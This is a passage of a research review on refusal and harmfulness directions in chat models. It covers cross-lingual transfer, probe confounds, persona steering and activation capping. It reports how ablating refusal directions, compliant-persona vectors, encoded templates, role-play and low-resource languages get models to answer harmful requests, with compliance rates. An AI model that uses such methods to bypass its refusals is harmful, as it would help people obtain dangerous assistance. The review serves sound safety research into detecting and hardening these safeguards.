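A probe meant to detect harmful requests can separate prompts by topic instead, for example if the harmful training prompts are about malware and the harmless ones are about cooking. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with five models and 70 pairs of requests, where both requests in a pair shared a topic but only one asked for something harmful. Directions computed from broad data had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. With new thresholds, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23 to 33%.

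Probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried them, despite the apparent convergence. The activations still separated the groups, but the old direction had missed much of the difference. A study that compares English chemistry questions with Thai fraud questions could have the same problem and attribute it to language.

Prompt length can change a raw score even if the activation points the same way. The score is a dot product, which equals the activation's magnitude times its cosine with the direction (times a constant if the direction isn't a unit vector), and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* notes that this magnitude varies with prompt length. Dividing each activation by its magnitude removes this effect, and in that paper it improved detection by 1.3 to 1.8 points on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A simpler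 check is how well prompt length alone separates the two groups. It gave an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.62 in Luo and colleagues' data and 0.51 on XSTest, so prompt length explains little of those results.

Templates can have a much larger effect. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals rather than using probes. They replaced letters in requests with look-alike characters and put the result in a template that announced the encoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in plain text, but 99% of both in encoded form. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a small improvement in safety. To find the cause, they put unencoded requests into the same template. In two of the four models tested, the template explained why the model no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and in a third the characters did.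 The same control would also suit tests of role-play, where the persona is only one part of the text around the request.

A poor translation can make a harmful request harmless or impossible to understand. If the request's harm score then falls, the signal may still be working correctly, because the request itself has changed. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model could decode the altered text before interpreting its refusals. Mistral 7B could not read one of the encodings and refused every request in it, harmful or harmless. Studies of languages need a similar comprehension check, and they also need to check that the translated request is still harmful.

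The identity of the request's last token is a less obvious confound at the position where researchers usually read the harmfulness direction. Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction at that position in models from 75 pretraining runs, all with the same safety training. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the last token explained 97 to 99% of the variation in how strongly prompts aligned with the direction. In the other four, it explained only 3 to 5%, and the researchers do not know what the direction tracked.

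The likely cause was the data used to compute the direction, in which 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The difference in means could therefore reflect how a request ended. Translation can change the final word or punctuation mark, and a wrapper can add text after the request. Either could change the score without changing how the model represents harm.

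The request's last token had less effect on the refusal direction, which the researchers read at a template token. It explained 19 to 57% of the variation in those readings. In pairs of models from different runs on the same kind of data, the model with the stronger refusal reading on a prompt also tended to refuse it more often. The correlation was 0.575, and 0.580 after the researchers removed the last token's effect.

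This result comes from small models and does not show that every published harmfulness direction tracks punctuation. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction changed models' answers in the reply inversion task, which a direction for punctuation alone should not do. But researchers can easily avoid the problem by giving harmful and harmless prompts the same endings, or measure it by comparing only prompts that end in the same token.

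## Does the refusal direction hold across languages?

Chat models refuse fewer harmful requests in many other languages than in English, and far fewer in low-resource languages, which have little training text. Steering a model with a refusal direction found in English controls refusal in nearly every language tested. Probes trained to detect harmful requests in English also work well in other major languages, but in low-resource languages their success depends on how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones.

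### Steering across 14 languages

Wang and colleagues carried out the main steering study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by running Arditi and colleagues' English prompts through Google Translate into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. In each language, they computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and kept 572 harmful prompts for testing. They translated the models' replies back into English, and WildGuard, a content moderation model, classified each reply as a refusal or as compliance.

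Before any intervention, the models complied with these shares of the harmful test prompts:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba was the clear exception.

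Ablating the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance in all the safety-aligned languages, in models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Compliance also rose in Yoruba, from 57% to 87% in Gemma 2 9B. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one. Ablating any of them brought compliance close to 90% or higher in the other safety-aligned languages, whatever their script or language family. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly, especially in Llama and Qwen.

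Adding the English, German or Thai direction had the opposite effect, reducing compliance with harmful requests to zero or nearly zero in most languages. In Yoruba, the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. This test used only harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether the models still answered harmless ones.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal vectors transferred between English and Chinese in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The same kind of vector had no measurable effect on a model that generates text from left to right.

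### How can the direction transfer if the model fails to refuse?

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 5. In English, this component is 7 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. In another language, it is 4 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. The difference in means points the same way in both languages, so the cosine similarity between the two differences is 1, but the length falls from 6 in English to 2 in the other language. The model answers the harmful requests in that language because 4 is below the threshold.

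Both interventions still work in this example. Ablation sets every component to zero, which removes any refusals in either language. Adding 4 raises the harmful requests to 8 and the harmless requests to 6, so the model refuses both. Successful steering therefore shows that the model responds to the direction in that language, but it doesn't show that the model places harmful and harmless requests far enough apart to refuse only the harmful ones.

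Wang and colleagues found something close to this pattern. The directions were nearly parallel across languages at the layers and token positions where the refusal directions worked best. But the harmful and harmless groups overlapped more outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the other group, *b*:

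$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If a harmful prompt is 3 units from the other harmful prompts on average and 5 from the harmless ones, its score is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. In Llama, the average score was 0.50 in English, but only 0.22 in German, 0.24 in Thai and 0.23 in Chinese.

The silhouette score explains only part of the failure to refuse. In Llama, the score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although Llama refused most harmful requests in German but few in Yoruba. The score uses distances in all dimensions, most of which may not affect refusal, and it rises when one group is very compact.

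In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues took harmful prompts in six languages and computed the difference between a model's average activations on the prompts it had answered and on those it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations of answered prompts made the model refuse at least 75% of them, and in several cases all of them. Adding it to the activations of refused prompts made the model answer between 20% and 100% of them. The answered and refused prompts therefore differed in their activations in a way that affected whether the model refused.

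### Filtered prompts and machine translation

Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts in each language if the model was less than 50% likely to open its response with a refusal. They estimated this likelihood much as Arditi and colleagues had scored candidate directions, but with refusal openings typical of each language.

The filter limits what the near-parallel directions can show. A Thai direction derived from prompts the model tends to refuse describes refusals in Thai. The model's activations may not move along that direction for the harmful requests it answers, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. The filter does not undermine the results for the English direction, because the models refuse nearly all the English prompts anyway and the 572 test prompts in each language were not filtered.

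Translation adds uncertainty, mainly for Yoruba. When the researchers translated the prompts back into English, their similarity in meaning to the originals was 72 out of 100 for Yoruba and 82 to 91 for the ten other reported languages. Any reply that is not a refusal counts as compliance, so a confused reply to a badly translated Yoruba prompt also raises the compliance rate.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

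Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. Ivanova checked the machine translations with a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. The table gives the share of harmful prompts with which the model complied:

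| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high numbers in the last two columns are hard to interpret, because the model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests. Ivanova therefore calculated a normalised effect, the share of the remaining refusals that ablation removed:

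$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *c* is the compliance rate before and after ablation. A value of 1 means that ablation removed every refusal, and 0 means that it changed nothing. For the English direction on Bashkir prompts, the effect is (0.977 − 0.879)/0.121 = 0.81. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{-0.157}{0.121} \approx -1.30$$

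The value is negative because the model refused more prompts after the ablation (27.8%) than before it (12.1%). It falls below −1 because the denominator is small. With a baseline refusal rate of 50%, the same drop in compliance would have given −0.31. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate after ablation is 68% to 76%, well below the baseline of 87.9%.

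Removing a refusal direction should not cause refusals, so the Bashkir direction probably captured something other than refusal, at least in part. Ablation may also have pushed some activations towards refusal, because it raises any negative component along that direction to zero.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language. The results support this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian (a normalised effect of 0.63) and raised it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (0.30). It had no effect on Tajik prompts, even though ablating the English direction removed most of the few refusals there.

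The geometry also differed from Wang and colleagues' results. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. At the layer where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The silhouette scores were 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir.

### A different representation, or too few refusals?

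A weak Bashkir direction could mean that the model represents refusal differently in Bashkir, or that it refused too few Bashkir prompts to give a reliable average. Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues' procedure, including the filter, but did not report how many prompts passed it.

A rough estimate suggests that very few prompts passed the filter. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and lists 260 harmful training prompts in each. If Ivanova's sets were the same size and the filter kept the same share of prompts as the model refuses in testing, about 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, instead of the intended 128. An average over so few activations, each with thousands of dimensions, is noisy.

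The effects of the English direction also support this explanation. In Bashkir and Tajik, ablating it removed more than 80% of the remaining refusals. Adding it lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. When the model does refuse in these languages, it therefore seems to use much the same mechanism as in English.

However, some evidence suggests that the representation differs across languages. When Ivanova compared directions at every layer, similarity to the English direction peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik, not at the extraction layer, 30. Part of the refusal signal may therefore appear at a different depth in these languages.

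Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found little similarity to English in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture. The researchers then measured how much of the English difference in means, **r**<sub>en</sub>, appears in the difference for another language, **r**<sub>ℓ</sub>:

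$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}}$$

The retained share equals the cosine similarity of the two vectors times the ratio of their lengths, so it falls if the vector rotates or the distance between the groups shrinks. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. In that case, the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili vector was about 59% as long as the English one. The culturally adapted prompts gave almost the same directions as the literal translations, so cultural references were not the main cause of the low shares.

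These results do not establish a separate harm representation either. Native speakers judged that the models understood several of the languages poorly, particularly Twi and Amharic. A model that does not understand a request can represent little of its harm. The study also did not intervene on the activations.

A fairer comparison would use an English direction computed from only 20 or 30 refused prompts. If that direction also failed, the shortage of refusals would be enough to explain the Bashkir and Tajik results. For now, the shortage is the simpler explanation for those two languages, though probably not for every low-resource language.

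### Do English-trained probes detect harm in other languages?

Aziz and colleagues tested detection as well as steering, in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The exact rates depend on the method. Llama failed to refuse about 50% of Korean prompts in this study but 29% in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a different judge.

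The researchers then computed one direction from pooled data for the ten high-resource languages. They call it a harmfulness direction, but ablating it cut refusals of harmful requests to below 15% in all three models, so it also acts as a refusal direction. Scores along this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several in which the model refused fewer than half of harmful requests.

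Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so thresholds from high-resource languages often worked badly there, especially in Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language were often enough to improve the threshold. This suggests that the shift in scores is a large part of the problem, although the scores of harmful and harmless prompts may also be closer together in these languages.

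Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this test was too easy. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions, which differ from the harmful ones in wording and style as well as in harmfulness. They trained English probes on two kinds of data and tested them in nine other languages. One kind used everyday instructions as the harmless prompts. The other came from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Some of the AUROC values were:

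| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, everyday harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya Expanse 8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

In Amharic, the XSTest probe was barely better than guessing. To check whether poor translation could explain the drop, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The match was about equally good for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, yet switching to XSTest lowered Qwen's AUROC by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But their measure, chrF, counts shared character sequences, so a translation may still score well if it changes a single word that determines whether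 an XSTest prompt is harmful.

Another possible cause is that the model's tokenizer breaks text in some languages into many small pieces, called tokens. Qwen used 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original. Across the nine languages, those with more tokens per English word tended to have larger drops in AUROC. Hindi was an exception, since it used slightly more tokens per English word than Amharic in Qwen, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of tokenization and training data.

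Balani and Panda conclude that the harm representation itself gets worse in low-resource languages, but they never trained a probe in the target language, so they can't rule out that the direction merely rotated. Their near-perfect English results may also be partly due to ordinary cross-validation, which can put prompts of the same type in both the training and test data. Tsatsos's probes, tested on unseen types of XSTest prompt, reached only about 0.9. The Qwen and Aya probes may have learned, in part, English phrasing that does not survive translation.

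Balani and Panda say the probe targets harmfulness, but it reads activations at the last token after the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that they follow the decision to refuse more than the judgement of harm. A probe at the last token of the request might transfer better or worse across languages.

### When the model still answers after detection

Aziz and colleagues combined detection and steering in one system. A classifier labels each prompt using ten dimensions of the activation, chosen from the high-resource languages' harm directions. The system then adds the pooled direction to the activations for prompts labeled harmful and removes it for those labeled harmless.

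The measure was the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages. With no examples from the target language, the system raised this difference from 15 to 39 points in Qwen and from 60 to 76 in Gemma, but lowered it from 27 to 19 in Llama. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, Llama's difference rose to 42. Llama's activations evidently contained a usable signal, but the classifier needed examples from the target language to use it.

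The remaining failures had different causes in different models. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 94% as harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, but adding the refusal direction had not made the model refuse. In Amharic, the classifier detected 84% of the harmful requests, but Qwen still answered 52% of all harmful requests after detection and steering.

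So an English direction may fail to restore refusals in a language where a probe can still detect harmful prompts. However, these detection rates come from PolyRefuse, whose harmless prompts are easy to classify. The researchers also tested their classifiers on prompts that native speakers had translated or written, including some about harms specific to Indonesia. The best classifier for Gemma had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.90 to 0.93, and the best one for Llama had 0.71 to 0.77. But the harmless prompts in this test were still translated everyday instructions.

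Oppong and colleagues found a similar mismatch between probes and directions. In Mistral, an English-trained probe gave harmful Swahili prompts elevated scores, even though the Swahili difference in means pointed slightly away from the English refusal direction. In one of their examples, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor understanding of the language cannot explain every failure to refuse.

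### Requests that mix languages

Switching between languages within a sentence, as many people do, can weaken refusals. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reports that mixing languages raised the success rate of harmful requests from 74.8% to 84.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts about locally relevant subjects. This is a behavioural result, so it does not show whether the harm signal also weakened.

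Mixing languages also somewhat affects separate text filters. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of prompts for image generators, the filter ShieldGemma passed 2.13% of prompts in mixed language but flagged the same prompts as unsafe once the foreign words were in English.

The closest evidence on probes concerns truthfulness. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question about a passage was correct. Singh created Hinglish text by replacing some content words, such as nouns and verbs, in Hindi text with English ones. On this text, probes trained on English had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94, and those trained on Hindi had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99.

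This is encouraging for harm probes, but the evidence is indirect. The probe identifies correct answers rather than harmful requests, and real Hinglish is less regular than text made with a dictionary. Some values also rest on very few examples. Mistral answered less than 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions correctly, so the probe had at most 22 correct answers to identify.

### Evidence from larger models

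Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) tested steering in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, by raising each activation's component along an English refusal direction to a fixed minimum. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa, but fell by 20 points in Arabic.

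This is weak evidence that steering improves with scale. Faruna did not measure how often the 70B model refused harmless requests after steering. The same method made the smaller Llama-3-8B refuse at least 96% of them. The Arabic result also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' success in steering smaller models in Arabic. The study's Arabic figures for Llama-3-8B contain an error, since a baseline refusal rate of 90% plus a gain of 21 points would make 111%.

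The evidence on detection in a large model is better. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) used activations from Llama-3.3-70B in *OMNIGUARD*. They chose layer 57, where translations of the same sentence were most alike compared with unrelated sentences. They then averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and trained a small neural network to classify prompts from these averages. The training data were 2,800 English prompts and their translations into about half of 73 languages, 20 of which were ciphers.

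The classifier averaged 86.2% accuracy across the 53 natural languages and 73.1% across the ciphers. On six multilingual test sets, it averaged 86.4%, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, a model trained on far more data to detect harmful text in many languages. The natural-language average shows that a single classifier can work across many languages when its training covers a wide range of them. It does not measure transfer from English alone, because it includes languages from the training data.

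## How do the model's own persona and its picture of the user affect refusal?

Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the character it has adopted, such as its default helpful assistant or a villain in a role-play, and partly on the kind of person it infers the user to be, such as someone altruistic or selfish. Researchers call both of these "personas" and have found directions for both, but they are different things, and a refusal probe doesn't measure either of them.

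### Steering towards a compliant persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li computed a direction for a "compliant" persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote eight system prompts that tell the model to answer everything in full and eight that tell it to be evasive, and combined each with 15 questions. GPT-4o scored the replies, and they kept about 200 of each kind that were coherent and showed the intended trait. The persona direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token before the reply.

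At layer 20, the cosine similarity between the persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona cannot suppress refusal by simply cancelling the refusal direction, since the two are far from opposite. But the cosine alone is not enough to rule this out, because adding a long vector can have a large effect even at a small cosine. They added the persona direction at three times a reference length, which in Llama also moves the activation 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 reference lengths against the refusal direction. Whether that shift is large depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction.

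The direction may also capture something narrower than a character. Several of the evasive prompts explicitly tell the model to refuse, so the direction partly reflects the difference between instructions to answer and instructions to refuse. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that instructed refusals are harder to control than safety refusals, so a low cosine similarity with the direction for safety refusals is unsurprising, whether or not a character is involved.

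Adding the persona direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. With the direction added, two safety classifiers marked 42.2% of Llama's replies as harmful. Another 56.2% fell into a category that Zhong and Li call "degenerate" and describe as typically incoherent or off-topic.

The share of incoherent replies is probably lower than the share counted as degenerate, because a reply counts as degenerate if it contains no stock refusal phrase and neither classifier marks it as harmful. The category can therefore also include safe answers and unusually worded refusals. It included 25.9% of the unmodified Qwen's replies. The steered models also answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently.

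### Where does the persona act?

Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes a refusal signal under the compliant persona, but that the persona stops later layers from expressing it. To test this, they added the refusal direction back before or after layer 20, or ablated the persona direction at one of four layers. GPT-4o also scored how much harmful information each reply leaked, from 0 to 3:

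| Intervention | Llama refusals | Llama leakage | Qwen refusals | Qwen leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 0.05 | 69.0% | 0.32 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 0.61 | 31.9% | 0.99 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 0.01 | 23.0% | 0.01 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 0.65 | 69.6% | 0.60 |
| Same, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 0.22 | 70.0% | 0.48 |
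| Same, persona ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 0.64 | 28.1% | 1.14 |
| Same, persona ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 0.07 | 67.1% | 0.37 |
| Same, persona ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 0.29 | 75.7% | 0.62 |
| Same, persona ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 0.54 | 38.3% | 1.06 |
| Same, random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 0.59 | 32.3% | 0.93 |

The near-complete recovery at layer 20 is the paper's headline result, but the design almost guarantees it. The steering and the ablation happen at the same layer, one straight after the other. If **v̂** is the unit persona direction and *c* is the amount added, the result is

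$$(\mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}) - \big(\hat{\mathbf{v}} \cdot (\mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}})\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{v}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

The ablation removes the added amount *c*, which undoes the steering before any later layer can use it. This leaves the ordinary model without its natural component along the persona direction, so the result shows only that the models hardly need this component to refuse. The failure at layer 18 is equally predictable, because that ablation comes before the persona is present.

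The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Two layers had already processed the steered activations by layer 22, but ablation there still recovered 88% of the lost refusals in Llama and all of them in Qwen. At layer 24, ablation recovered only 50% and 17%, respectively. Most of the effect therefore still depended on the persona component at layer 22, but by layer 24 much of it had spread to other parts of the activation. Ablating a random direction at layer 22 recovered almost nothing, but this is a weak control because activations have thousands of dimensions and usually have only a very small component along a random direction.

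The failure of the early refusal addition is poor evidence that the persona blocks a refusal signal. The classifiers marked 95.8% of Llama's replies in this condition as harmful, but nearly all of those verdicts came from one classifier, Llama Guard 3, and the leakage score was only 0.01, lower than for the unmodified model. The two additions together may have damaged the output. When Zhong and Li ablated the persona at layer 22, also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 reduced Llama's stock refusals from 85.9% of prompts to 31.9%. They acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on the ablations.

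Late addition restored refusals to their normal level in Qwen and partly restored them in Llama. But it may do little more than make refusal words more likely. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers when choosing a direction because of this risk. In Llama, late addition at layer 22 raised refusals to 42.8% without lowering the leakage score.

The experiments support the limited claim that a vector added at layer 20 can stop a model refusing, and that much of its effect depends on how the layers after 22 process it. They do not show that personas normally act this late, because a persona described in a prompt can influence the model from the first layer, while a vector added at layer 20 cannot affect earlier layers. A better test would describe the persona in the prompt, add no vector, and ablate the persona direction at each layer in turn.

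Reblitz-Richardson set personas in words and ablated the refusal direction in the model OLMo. Before ablation, compliance with borderline requests differed between personas. Ablation raised overall compliance from 75% to 100%, and the differences between personas shrank towards zero. They would shrink if personas worked by changing refusal, but they would also shrink under any intervention that made the model comply with everything.

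### The Assistant Axis

Compliance is only one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its default character. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the axis as follows:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had the model answer the same 240 questions under each prompt.
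2. Another model judged whether each reply fully played the role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the replies that did.
3. They computed the same average for replies in the model's default character.
4. They subtracted the mean of the role averages from the default average.

The resulting axis points from role-play towards the default assistant. It is also close to the direction in which the roles vary most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lie near the assistant end, while roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other.

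The Assistant Axis and the refusal direction are different. When Zhong and Li computed their own version of the axis in the two smaller models, its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. They also affect behaviour differently. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the axis during role-play attacks, the rate of harmful replies fell substantially, but refusals rose only slightly. The models mostly kept discussing the subject but gave harmless advice.

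Role-play also seems to build on the model's default character without fully replacing it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 4B in four roles, including a teacher and a dog. The roles kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added their own, increasingly in later layers. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked this core. The core might help explain why models can still refuse while in character, but the study's prompts were emotional remarks, not harmful requests.

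*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona initially answered more harmful requests than models without one, but also refused more harmless ones. Greater permissiveness would explain only the first change. The persona may have made it harder for the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although the study measured behaviour, not activations. As the conversations went on, the models with personas refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like models without one.

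### What moves a model along the axis?

A model can leave its default character without an attack. Lu and colleagues had a second model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

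The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just said. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice and pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature moved replies away from the assistant end. Technical questions, editing and requests for practical instructions kept them there.

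Such ordinary requests can even return the model to its assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information and consistently answered unethical questions. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Models may drift in different ways. Danilov and colleagues identified features that mark an immersive, theatrical state, which they regard as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. When users expressed strong emotions, Gemma sometimes entered this state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns.

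Drift matters for safety, but a model's position on the axis is only a moderate guide to harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions to create 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The absolute correlation between position after the first turn and the rate of harmful replies on the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end rarely preceded harmful ones. Further away, the rate of harmful replies also depended on the role. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

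### Limiting how far a model can drift

To keep models near their default character, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which sets a minimum for the component along the axis. With **â** as the unit vector along the axis and τ as the minimum, the formula is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \min(\hat{\mathbf{a}} \cdot \mathbf{x} - \tau,\ 0)\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}$$

If τ is 5 and an activation's component is 3, the minimum term is −2, and subtracting it raises the component to 5. A component of 7 stays the same, whereas steering would have changed both.

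The researchers tested capping in Qwen and Llama on 1,100 role-play attacks. Across the study's three models, such attacks produced harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the attack. The best settings, which capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship behind much of this work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary.

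If 65 to 89% of attacks succeed at first, about 26 to 35% still succeed after a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the settings using results from these same attacks and from capability tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new attacks. None of the capability tests measured refusals of harmless requests.

Capping does not remove behaviour that a model has learned in training. *Social Priors* (2026) trained four versions of a model to have different expectations about trust and cooperation. All four moved away from the assistant end of the axis, but capping left their expectations essentially unchanged.

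The minimum also has to suit the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish. Two independent Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.89 with each other, so noise does not explain the low Swahili value. When the minimum was set on English data, the model's default state met it in English but fell below it in all 30 other languages. Applying the English cap everywhere would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages, especially low-resource ones.

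The rotation had less effect on behaviour. In a role-play attack in nine languages, steering towards the assistant end reduced the share of fully harmful replies from 51% to 23%. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from that end, using each language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful replies than using the English axis.

### What the model infers about the user

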